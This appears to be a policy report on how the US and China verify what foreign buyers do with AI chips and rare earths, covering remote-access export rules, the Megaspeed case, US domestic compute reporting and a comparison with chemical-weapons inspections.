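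The Chinese government has not published its reasons for each import decision, and no public American proposal has offered it tracking on equal terms. Washington could learn more by offering to let Chinese officials run the servers that time replies from chips in China, share the results, and do the same for chips in the United States. Acceptance would show that Beijing does not object to all tracking. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because Beijing might simply want fewer Nvidia chips.

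## Foreign data centres: chips in exchange for oversight

Chinese companies that could not import H200s could still rent American chips in Malaysia or Singapore, and until November 2026 this required no American licence. BIS concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing power over a network fell outside its export rules, and it repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS generally counted something as an export if hardware or code left the country, but a customer in Shanghai who sends data to a server in Malaysia and gets an answer back receives neither.

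Serial numbers and timed replies don't help against this kind of access, because the chips stay where they should be. But the data centre's operator at least knows who pays the bills. From 2024, American officials tried to hold foreign operators responsible for their customers, first by offering easier access to chips in return for disclosure, and later by requiring a licence.

### Trusted status for foreign operators

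In October 2024 BIS opened its validated end user programme to data centres. Five Chinese companies had joined the programme in 2007, promising to admit American reviewers in return for receiving goods without individual licences. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) says the expansion is meant to build "trusted ecosystems" for the use of advanced chips.

An operator that wants the status has to tell BIS who owns it, who its current and likely customers are, and how it protects its buildings and network. It must also agree to on-site reviews by American officials, keep an inventory and report twice a year. A committee drawn from several US departments decides whether to approve the operator.

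In return, BIS gives a validated operator one standing approval to receive nearly every controlled item its data centre needs, except certain military goods, without a separate licence for each shipment. An operator installing 10,000 chips in ten batches could avoid ten applications, each of which might take 90 days or more.

The programme was voluntary, and an operator that found the questions too intrusive could keep applying for ordinary licences. This made it a fairly straightforward exchange of information for faster access to chips. But BIS alone set the terms and could change them, which it did within four months.

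### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out in the last week of the Biden administration. It would have required a licence for advanced AI chips almost everywhere, but eased the requirement according to the buyer's country. Eighteen close allies would have been able to buy chips with few limits, while China and the other D:5 countries would have remained barred. Most other countries would each have had a quota equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027.

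A company could get chips beyond its country's quota by obtaining one of two new types of validated end user status. "Universal" status was for companies from the United States and the 18 allies, and let them build in many countries under one approval. "National" status was open to companies from most other places, but each approval covered only one country. Holders of universal status had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. American holders also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

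That last condition would have required American companies to calculate how their computing power was divided between the United States and other countries, and to satisfy BIS about the division. It would not have given foreign governments the right to see the figures, although a mutual agreement would need this kind of data.

Exporters were to comply with most of the changes from 15 May 2025 and with the rest from January 2026, according to *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. They never had to, because in May 2025, after protests from industry and from American partners and allies, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to Morrison Foerster. The replacement took 18 months, during which companies were unsure which parts of the old rule still applied.

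Foreign governments objected to a system they had not agreed to, and the US government dropped it, so these governments had some influence without a formal say. But a buyer that had planned a data centre around trusted status had no treaty or contract to invoke when the terms changed.

### The Gulf deals

With the quotas gone, the Trump administration negotiated directly with some large buyers. The best-known deals are with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, whose governments have the money and energy for very large data centres. Both countries do a lot of business with Chinese companies, and American officials worried that chips there might end up with those companies.

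The public terms are general. When Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus. The White House said that the UAE would bring its national-security rules closer to American ones and protect American technology against diversion. American companies were to run data centres there, and operators would have to check who their customers were. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements.

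The announcements leave out most of what an outsider needs to judge those requirements. They don't state how often American officials may visit, whether G42 and Humain must report customers' names or only serial numbers, or what happens after a breach. The licences presumably cover these points, but American law keeps licensing information confidential by default. The Emirati government may know the terms because it took part in the negotiations, but other buyers can't easily tell whether they are getting a worse deal.

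One public term looks more balanced. The Emirates promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home. An investor can learn a lot about a site it partly owns, including how many chips are there and how heavily they are used. But this would fall far short of a right to inspect, because it would be commercial information about one project, and the American government can restrict what foreign investors see.

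### Chinese companies outside China

A Chinese company could also set up a subsidiary in, say, Malaysia to buy the chips. BIS had required a licence for such sales since November 2023, wherever the subsidiary was.

The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into its new worldwide licensing system. When BIS stopped enforcing that system, some exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, states that a sale of advanced chips still needed a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.

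BIS took a year to clear up a question that its own announcement had created. The guidance does not estimate how many chips exporters sold to Chinese subsidiaries during that year in the belief that the rules allowed it. BIS also told bona fide data-centre operators that, "until further notice", they did not have to stop using their chips because of the guidance. The guidance covered only who receives the chips, so a Malaysian company with no Chinese owner could still buy them and rent all of them to Chinese customers.

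### The November 2026 rule

The rule BIS issued on 16 November 2026 closed much of that route by setting a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP for computing power supplied to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre will exceed the threshold. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter can't protect itself by not asking.

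Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second on ordinary data. That figure already counts each multiply-and-add as two operations, so it only has to be multiplied by the bit length:

TPP of an H100 = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

TechCrunch calculated a similar figure, about 750, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). The H200 has the same rating. For Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of roughly 36,000, the limit is about 330 chips. The number of chips allowed will keep falling as chips get faster unless BIS raises the threshold.

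A cluster of 760 H100s is small by the standards of the largest AI developers. Running at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, the chips would perform about 8 × 10²³ operations in 30 days. They would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have started to control a model's weights. A site within the threshold can therefore serve ordinary business customers and support a fair amount of research, but it cannot train a leading model on its own.

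The rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers" to stop operators from getting round the limit by spreading their Chinese customers over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a company has three sites in Malaysia and rents 300 H100s at each to Chinese firms. Each site supplies about 4.7 million TPP, well under the limit. If the sites are linked, the total is about 14.2 million and the company needs a licence.

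The law firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they sell to these customers from the rest. This is sensible advice, but it also points to a weakness in the rule. A Chinese developer could rent 750 H100s from each of 20 unconnected companies and have 15,000 without any company exceeding the threshold. It would struggle to train one large model on them, because the sites would have to exchange data constantly, which might make them count as linked. Running a finished model for millions of users is easier to divide, since each site can answer its own share of the requests. BIS wants to prevent both, but the rule is better suited to preventing training.

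### Customers who come later, and those already there

The duty continues after the chips arrive. If a data centre later starts selling more than the threshold to Chinese companies, American law requires its owner or operator to get a licence, even if that company took no part in the original export and no new chips are shipped. The EAR often exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts, but an operator can't rely on that exemption here.

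Operators already selling that much when BIS published the rule have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". These would mainly affect future chip purchases, so an operator with no plans to expand may not fear them much.

BIS relied on a 2018 export-control law to put the rule into force before taking comments, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Companies can comment until 19 January, about four weeks before the operators' deadline. Some comments will probably address earlier data-centre deals that involved remote access by Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of those deals "contestable". Operators could reasonably have believed that such deals were allowed, given the positions BIS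 took in 2009 and 2014.

BIS will review licence applications case by case rather than impose a ban, and applicants will probably have to disclose a good deal about their Chinese customers to have any chance of approval. Even if BIS approves most applications, it will learn who rents large amounts of American computing power abroad.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS reasons that these don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be worth a lot to Chinese internet companies with foreign customers, but it is difficult to police because an H100 that ranks videos can also train a language model. Inspectors can't detect this misuse by counting chips. Somebody would have to examine what the chips compute, which is what American export officials are least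 able to determine.

### Five countries and one exclusion

The new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS bases the requirement on the risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The rule's summary does not mention consulting the country concerned.

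Because companies with American headquarters are exempt, the requirements for a data centre in Malaysia depend on the owner as follows:

| Owner's headquarters | Licence to receive advanced chips? | Licence to supply more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese firms? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | Yes |
| United States | No, if the exporter reports the sale | Yes |
| China | Yes, since 2023 | Yes |

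Data centres abroad face the same rules on customers whether their owners are American or not. An American cloud company in Malaysia that rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer needs a licence, just as its Malaysian competitor does. (A data centre in Virginia needs none, because nobody exported its chips.) But the rules on obtaining chips depend on the owner. If two neighbouring data centres had the same guards, software and customers, only the non-American one would have to wait for BIS approval to get its chips.

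The stated concern about diversion partly justifies this exemption. BIS can demand records from an American parent company, and prosecutors can charge its executives without extraditing anyone. The company has more to lose from a breach if most of its business is in the United States. BIS has few officials to review licences, so it makes sense for them to concentrate on buyers they can't easily reach in other ways. BIS still learns about exempt sales from the exporter's reports.

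A parent company's nationality is only a rough guide to the risk that chips will be diverted. The three men in the Super Micro indictment had ties to an American server maker. A Japanese bank's data centre in Singapore may be safer than an American start-up's, yet only the bank needs a licence. Exempting American companies from the licence requirement also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage in countries where the administration wants to sell American AI. This serves the administration's exports programme but has little to do with smuggling.

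Much of the imbalance in American checks comes from what the law omits, such as any duty to track chips within the United States, and whether anyone intended that imbalance is debatable. The exclusion is harder to dismiss as unintended, because the American rule expressly distinguishes between two companies operating in the same foreign country under the same local laws.

### Megaspeed

The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres with Nvidia chips. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive four days earlier, after acknowledging a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Inquisitr relays an Axios report that Commerce had delayed action on remote access over the previous year, despite pressure from the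 Treasury and Trump's approval on three occasions. Lutnick reportedly feared more trade tension with China. The United States didn't need another country's consent to close the gap, so the delay came from disagreement among its own officials.

Megaspeed is accused of passing Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through subsidiaries in the region. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, values the shipments in question at more than $7.5 billion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections.

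Other reports give different totals, partly because they count different things. Inquisitr, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Megaspeed bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips and arranged nearly $12 billion of orders for Chinese companies. Johnson describes the $12 billion as deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia for chips, some of which may have gone to China. At $40,000 a chip, including its share of the server, these sums would buy about 100,000 to 300,000 chips.

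A chip "for" a Chinese company may also never have gone to China. If Megaspeed rented out chips in a Malaysian data centre, that was probably legal before November 2026. If it passed chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary or shipped them to China, that required a licence. The public figures don't separate these cases, so they are a poor guide to how much of the business, if any, was unlawful.

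The most concrete evidence comes from Indonesia, where officials raided the office of Megaspeed's subsidiary earlier in 2026 as part of an inquiry that the FBI had requested. They found unused server racks without graphics processors, which suggests that nobody ever installed the chips at that site. The chips could be in China, in a warehouse, or in another data centre.

BIS agents could not have carried out that raid because they are not allowed to investigate abroad. The United States can write a rule that binds a company in Jakarta, but it may need the Indonesian government's help to find out what is in the building, and that gives Indonesia something to bargain with.

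If the chips disappeared before installation, a rule about renting would not have helped. The new licence for the five countries is more relevant, since BIS could now refuse such a sale, or make inspections a condition of it, before anything shipped. A reviewer who could not check the customer list could still accept a false one.

### How governments and companies responded

The first responses from South-East Asian governments were cautious. Singapore's digital and trade ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). A government spokesperson added that Singapore did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get round other countries' laws. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the government was prepared for the rule and did not want Thailand to be a transit point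 for chips bound for China. She said it would look more closely at data centres. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking companies about its effects.

CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, and that analysts warn closer scrutiny could slow the industry. Three days before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into the country and, if so, whether they had done it legally.

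These governments have their own reasons to stop smuggling. A reputation as a smuggling route could deter honest investors, and CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) presents the rule as both a risk to the region's reputation and a chance to strengthen its own oversight. The political adjustment may be harder. Wen (2026) points out in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* that the region was attractive partly because it was eager to do business with both Washington and Beijing, and to bring together American computing power and Chinese demand. Above 12,000,000 TPP, that business now depends on an American licence.

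Companies mostly wanted to know what the rule meant. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports a call in Malaysia for guidance and support on the licensing requirements. Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American data-centre company Digital Realty, pointed out that the rule was still interim.

A few days earlier, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had restated Beijing's opposition to American export controls, saying that they disrupt supply chains and serve nobody's interests. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said that America's most advanced chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That applies only to the most advanced chips, since Commerce had approved the sale of hundreds of thousands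 of other AI chips to Chinese companies.

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, was seeking to negotiate "trusted access" for legitimate businesses, according to Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*. CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reports that by 18 November Singapore and the US had agreed to follow up on arrangements for such access. Teo said Singapore was still investigating Megaspeed, according to Stan (2026), in *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*. AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) adds that the two countries had agreed to keep in touch about the Megaspeed and Super Micro cases.

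### Reciprocity or a price

Reciprocal verification means that each party accepts the checks it applies to the other, and none of these arrangements comes close to that. The validated operator, the Gulf companies and the Malaysian data centre all provide information as well as money in exchange for chips. Such deals might count as reciprocal in the everyday sense, since each side gets something it wants and a buyer that dislikes the terms can, at least in theory, refuse them.

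Supporters of the American approach can answer that the buyers don't need anything more. Malaysia wants a steady supply of chips and a data-centre industry that investors trust. It is not racing the United States to build the most powerful AI model, so it gains little from knowing how many chips Microsoft runs in Virginia. Bank lending is similarly one-sided, since a bank asks for a borrower's accounts without showing its own, and few people call that unfair.

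This is probably right about what Malaysia wants. But a bank can't usually change a loan's terms after paying it out, whereas BIS offered trusted status in October 2024, announced quotas in January 2025, dropped them in May and imposed licences 18 months later. Third countries would gain more from promises about the terms than from a tour of data centres in Virginia. The United States could promise notice before the rules change, a firm deadline for decisions, a copy of inspectors' findings, and the same licensing for American-owned data centres as for local ones. Each promise would reduce BIS's freedom to close loopholes quickly, which is the main advantage of acting alone.

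Offering chips in exchange for oversight also works only with buyers who want the chips. China kept most of its licensed H200s waiting in Hong Kong, so offering more is unlikely to secure much access in China. China also has far more reason than Malaysia to care about American computing power.

Host governments have one option that needs no American concession. American-owned data centres in Singapore, for example, are subject to Singapore's laws, so its government could require them to report their chips and large customers, just as BIS requires of foreign operators. It could then offer to exchange those reports for BIS's findings on Singaporean companies. The reports would not cover computing power inside the United States, but they would let a foreign government check American companies on roughly the terms that Washington applies to foreign ones.

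## What the US government can see of computing power at home

American companies have had to answer some of the questions that BIS now asks foreign data centres. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect regular reports on the country's largest AI training runs and computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Several newer checks on American AI companies cover models and company conduct, but none restored the duty to report clusters.

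### The 2023 reporting duty

Biden's order (Federal Register, 2023) required developers of powerful general-purpose models to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and how the models performed in safety tests. It also required anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power.

The order set provisional thresholds that only very large projects would cross. A model counted if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, so a cluster of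 H100s would have reached the threshold at:

10²⁰ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 101,000 chips

Counting 8-bit instead of 16-bit operations would halve that number, and the order did not specify which to count. By comparison, a foreign data centre now needs an American licence to supply Chinese companies with the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The domestic threshold, counted in 16-bit operations, was more than 130 times as high, and an American company that crossed it only had to file a report.

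The two reporting duties reinforced each other. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, would complete 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. A developer could have stayed below the cluster threshold by using half as many chips for twice as long, but it would still have had to report the model.

In January 2024 BIS sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models. That September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would have had to notify BIS every quarter of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months, and to answer its questions within 30 days. The rule would have applied to the foreign branches of American companies and to anyone in the United States. BIS also suggested raising the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second and removing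 the words "single datacenter" so that the rule would cover clusters spread over several buildings.

BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that reporting would take new respondents about 5,000 hours a year in total. If all 15 had to report, each would spend about 330 hours a year, a small burden for a company that could afford 100,000 chips.

Other governments would have learned nothing from the reports. BIS wanted them so that it could judge whether the American defence industry could obtain and rely on AI models. It proposed to collect them under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that forbids publishing such information unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm national defence. The act also allows officials to inspect a company's "premises or property", but BIS did not propose visits to confirm the answers, so it would mostly have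 relied on the companies' own figures for the size of their clusters.

BIS had not finalised the proposal when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The AI Action Plan did not recommend bringing the reports back. BIS presumably still has the answers to its 2024 survey, but after nearly three years of building they are a poor guide to what American companies own today. Exporters of H200s to China must file sales figures, which give BIS a partial count but don't show which data centres hold the chips or what the chips are running.

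Since 2025, policy has been more of an obstacle to domestic reporting than law. A president could order the surveys again as long as Congress keeps the Defense Production Act in force.

### Identity checks on foreign cloud customers

Biden's order also directed Commerce to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that used their services to train a model large enough to be useful in cyberattacks. The provisional threshold was again 10²⁶ operations. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to verify their customers' identities and keep records of their names, addresses, means of payment and the IP addresses from which they logged in.

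Commerce published a proposed rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when Biden left office, and apparently has not since. Trump's revocation left in place an older order, from January 2021, that also calls for identity checks on foreign cloud customers, so Commerce could still revive the idea.

The checks would take place in the United States but would reveal more about foreign companies than about American ones. Suppose a Chinese company and an American one each rent 50,000 chips in the same Virginia data centre to train similar models. The cloud company would have to report the Chinese customer but not the American one. The report would be valuable for export control, because the November 2026 rule on remote access does not cover chips that were never exported. A foreign government would learn nothing from it about how much computing power American developers were using.

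### Checks on models and companies

The main measures that apply to American developers at the end of 2026 differ in what they cover and in who receives the results:

| Measure | What it covers | Compulsory? | Who receives the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal review before release, June 2026 | Models | No | US officials |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Models and company conduct | Yes, for developers of the largest models | The public, and state officials for incidents and some risk assessments |
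| White House Accord, September 2026 | Company conduct, including how companies control their models | No | The outside auditor and a committee of the company's board |

The federal review builds on voluntary agreements that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation already had to test some developers' models. An order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. According to Newsday (2026), he had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he feared that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) likens the new framework to Biden's. The comparison is fair for models, but Biden's framework was compulsory and also covered computing clusters.

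Outsiders know little about how the review works. In September, the advocacy group ARI and its allies asked Trump to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects to a "confidential process" for giving the government early access to models. Officials may ask developers about the chips they used, but they don't need that information to test a model.

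SB 53 has more legal force. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish information about each new model and report serious safety incidents to California's emergency services office. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send California summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Computing power determines which companies the law covers, but they don't have to disclose how many chips they have. The law may not last. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI laws, describes a White House proposal to override state AI laws, though Congress had not enacted the proposal by July.

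Trump announced the Accord on 29 September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest owners of AI data centres, did not sign. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the result as self-regulation built on independent audits and internal controls.

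The companies agreed that by the end of December each would set up an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

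A Malaysian operator that misses the remote-access rule's deadline of 17 February 2027 may lose access to American chips, whereas an American developer that misses its Accord deadline two weeks earlier breaks no law. Different rules are justified because, as supporters of the Accord could point out, an American company with no safety team poses a different danger from one sending chips to a military rival. But that difference does not justify assuming that companies in the United States need less checking.

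### What other governments can learn

None of these measures gives another state a right to the results. Chinese officials can read what companies publish under SB 53, but they can't ask follow-up questions or inspect the records behind it.

Some friendly governments have learned more by dealing with developers. In late 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 1 June 2026 the European Commission confirmed that it had agreed with Anthropic on access to the company's Mythos model, according to PPC Land. Such access depends on the developer's willingness, and it lets a government learn what a particular model can do. Brussels would not find out from it how many chips Anthropic uses or whether the company is training a larger model.

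### Foreign inspectors at American chemical plants

A treaty that let foreign inspectors into American data centres would have to respect constitutional limits on searches and protect trade secrets and classified work. Congress faced the same problems with the chemical industry in the 1990s, and international inspectors have visited American plants since May 2000.

Because many ordinary industrial chemicals can be used to make chemical weapons, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare plants that handle certain substances and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress, noted that earlier arms-control treaties had rarely affected private manufacturers. One exception was a US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which put inspectors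 at missile plants.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which checks foreign buyers of chips, also receives foreign inspectors at American chemical plants. It had hosted 67 inspections by February 2006 and its hundredth by January 2009.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and businesses from unreasonable searches, and normally requires a warrant. In *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996), a Justice Department lawyer explained to a Senate subcommittee why chemical weapons inspections would be lawful. He argued that most owners would consent, making a warrant unnecessary. If an owner refused, the government could ask a judge for an administrative warrant, which requires no evidence of wrongdoing, only that inspectors chose the site under reasonable standards set in advance. Businesses have weaker privacy rights than households, and those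 in closely regulated industries have weaker rights still.

Congress followed this approach in 1998. An owner may refuse consent "for any reason or no reason". The Bureau of Industry and Security must then show a judge, among other things, that the plant has to report under the treaty, that the OPCW selected it according to the rules, and that the visit stays within the yearly limits.

Challenge inspections are harder to reconcile with the Constitution. A member that suspects another of cheating can request one at any site, declared or not. If an American owner refuses, the government needs a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause that someone has broken the law, and a rival's accusation may not be enough. The treaty lets governments take account of their constitutional obligations, so the Justice Department concluded that the United States would still be in compliance if an inspection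 did not go ahead for lack of a warrant.

Congress also gave the president power to refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how often a president would use this power when another member seriously suspected a violation.

### Protecting trade secrets

Companies worried most about losing trade secrets, according to FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a legal guide for businesses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* suggests protecting them by covering sensitive equipment, logging off computers, blacking out irrelevant parts of records and planning a route that avoids certain rooms. The American team decides whether a request for access is reasonable. Inspectors get up to 96 hours at plants handling the second most dangerous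 class of chemicals, and 24 hours at most other plants.

The law sets further limits. Unless the treaty requires it, inspectors may not examine financial, pricing, personnel or research data, and samples may not leave the country for analysis. An FBI agent joins the Bureau of Industry and Security on visits. Officials from the environmental and workplace-safety regulators may not attend, presumably so that owners don't fear fines unrelated to weapons. The president can reject an individual inspector, and no court can review the decision.

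The law that the Bureau of Industry and Security applies at these plants lets a company sue the US government if an inspector reveals the company's secrets. Once the company presents reasonable initial proof, the government has to disprove the claim. A foreign inspector whose leak costs the government money faces sanctions for ten years or more, as does any foreign company that knowingly helped.

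Even with these protections, findings were shared outside the United States. The OPCW writes the final report, and BIS passes a copy to the plant. The U.S. Code keeps companies' confidential information from the public but requires officials to give it to the OPCW and other member states when the treaty provides for it. Other governments therefore have a legal right to some information about private American factories, and they accept a duty to share the same kind of information about their own.

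The plants' owners are much better protected than foreign buyers of chips. If an American chemical company turns inspectors away, BIS must persuade a judge to let them in, and the law bars officials from making the company waive its constitutional rights to get a government contract or benefit. The owner of the hypothetical data centre near Kuala Lumpur risks its future licences if it refuses a visit, and has no right to see what the inspectors wrote. The Constitution explains part of this difference, because its protection against searches does not generally extend to foreign companies abroad. But it does not prevent BIS from giving the Malaysian owner a copy of the findings.

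### The same rules in a data centre

Counting chips would fit the model of chemical weapons inspections quite well. International inspectors could compare a random sample of serial numbers in a Virginia data centre with the owner's declaration. With the screens off, they could do this without seeing any models or customer data. The OPCW's time limits would probably be long enough, since a sample of about 60 chips can reveal a sizeable discrepancy.

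Verifying what the chips compute would be much harder. In a chemical plant, the owner can often cover a secret process with a sheet while inspectors test for a banned substance. In a data centre, the training records that would show whether a developer had respected a limit may also contain its most valuable research. If Congress copied the chemical law's protection for research data, inspectors might not see those records unless an AI treaty expressly required it. The chemical industry strongly supported its treaty, according to the Justice Department, but AI developers would have more to fear from inspection because a rival could run a model immediately after stealing its weights.

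The legal argument for administrative warrants would also need some groundwork before it could apply to data centres. It relied on chemical plants being closely regulated and on their owners having declared them, and so knowing to expect inspections. Data centres are less regulated, and their owners no longer have to declare even the largest clusters to Washington. Congress could fix this by requiring declarations and setting neutral rules for choosing which sites to inspect. A revived version of the 2023 reporting requirement could supply the declarations, although BIS designed it for a purely domestic purpose.

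Classified work would leave a larger gap. A president could bar inspectors from any site used by the military or intelligence agencies, including some commercial data centres that also serve ordinary customers. The United States could hardly deny China the same exception, and each country could then keep inspectors out of the sites that most worried the other. Inspectors visit some American nuclear sites despite a similar exception, but an AI agreement would lose much of its value if the exempt data centres could train the models it was meant to limit.

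American AI companies therefore face some scrutiny, but most of it is voluntary and concerns their models. Their computing power largely escapes it, because the US government gave up its own regular reports in 2025 and no public law or agreement lets another state inspect an American data centre. The chemical inspections suggest that the Constitution is not the obstacle to foreign inspection. American law could accommodate foreign inspectors who count chips at declared sites, if Congress and the president decided that the access the United States got in return was worth it.

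## China's licensing checks on foreign buyers and the 2025 mutual suspension

China also makes foreign companies explain what they do with its exports. It mines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and refines more than 90 per cent of the supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Manufacturers need some of these metals for the strong magnets in electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles, and have few other suppliers. In autumn 2025 the United States and China widened their export controls within ten days of each other, then suspended the new measures for a year.

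### What buyers of rare earths must disclose

In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced broad tariffs, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and customs administration began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. The requirement applies to every destination.

The Chinese exporter applies for the licence, but the foreign buyer has to supply much of the information. The buyer certifies who will use the goods and for what, and promises not to change the use or pass the goods on without MOFCOM's permission. MOFCOM then has 45 working days, or about nine weeks, to decide.

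Officials often asked for more than the certificate. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that MOFCOM was asking Western companies for production details and confidential customer lists. The same month CLEPA, the European car-parts association, complained that the authorities had approved only about a quarter of the hundreds of applications since April. It added that procedures seemed to vary between provinces and that officials had sometimes asked for information that would expose intellectual property.

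A German company that wants Chinese magnets for its electric motors may have to tell MOFCOM which carmakers buy the motors, even though Chinese motor makers compete for the same customers. It can't know who else in the Chinese government will see the list. MOFCOM's purpose is reasonable, since the same magnet could go into a car or a missile, and MOFCOM can tell which only by tracing the chain of customers. BIS questions data centres about their customers for much the same reason.

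The checks that companies have described take place on paper, without visits from Chinese officials. Under regulations in force since December 2024, MOFCOM can put a foreign buyer on a watch list if it can't verify the end use because the buyer won't cooperate. Exporters must then file a risk assessment before supplying that buyer and can't use simplified licensing. The watch list works much like the American Unverified List, and China also has a control list that resembles the Entity List. In mid-2026 MOFCOM put 20 Japanese entities on each list, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from the city of Shenzhen.

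These checks go one way. The German company gets its magnets, but neither it nor its government gains the right to inspect China's stocks or see how MOFCOM uses the customer lists.

### The October 2025 rules on goods made abroad

The 2024 regulations also let MOFCOM control some goods made outside China. Geopolitechs' *China's new export control regulations* traces the idea to American rules that had stopped the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron from selling advanced chipmaking machines to Chinese customers. The Chinese version was looser, providing only that MOFCOM "may" require a licence. Covington's *China promulgates new dual use export control regulations* (2024) noted that the text did not specify how MOFCOM would use this power.

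On 9 October 2025, MOFCOM issued six notices that added five rare earths to the controlled list, along with some battery materials, superhard materials and processing technologies. Jones Day's *China imposes extraterritorial export control measures over rare earth items* (2025) explains that one of them, No. 61, covered foreign goods containing certain Chinese rare earths, foreign goods made with certain Chinese technologies, and the Chinese materials themselves once they had left China. BIS claims jurisdiction over American goods and technology abroad in similar ways.

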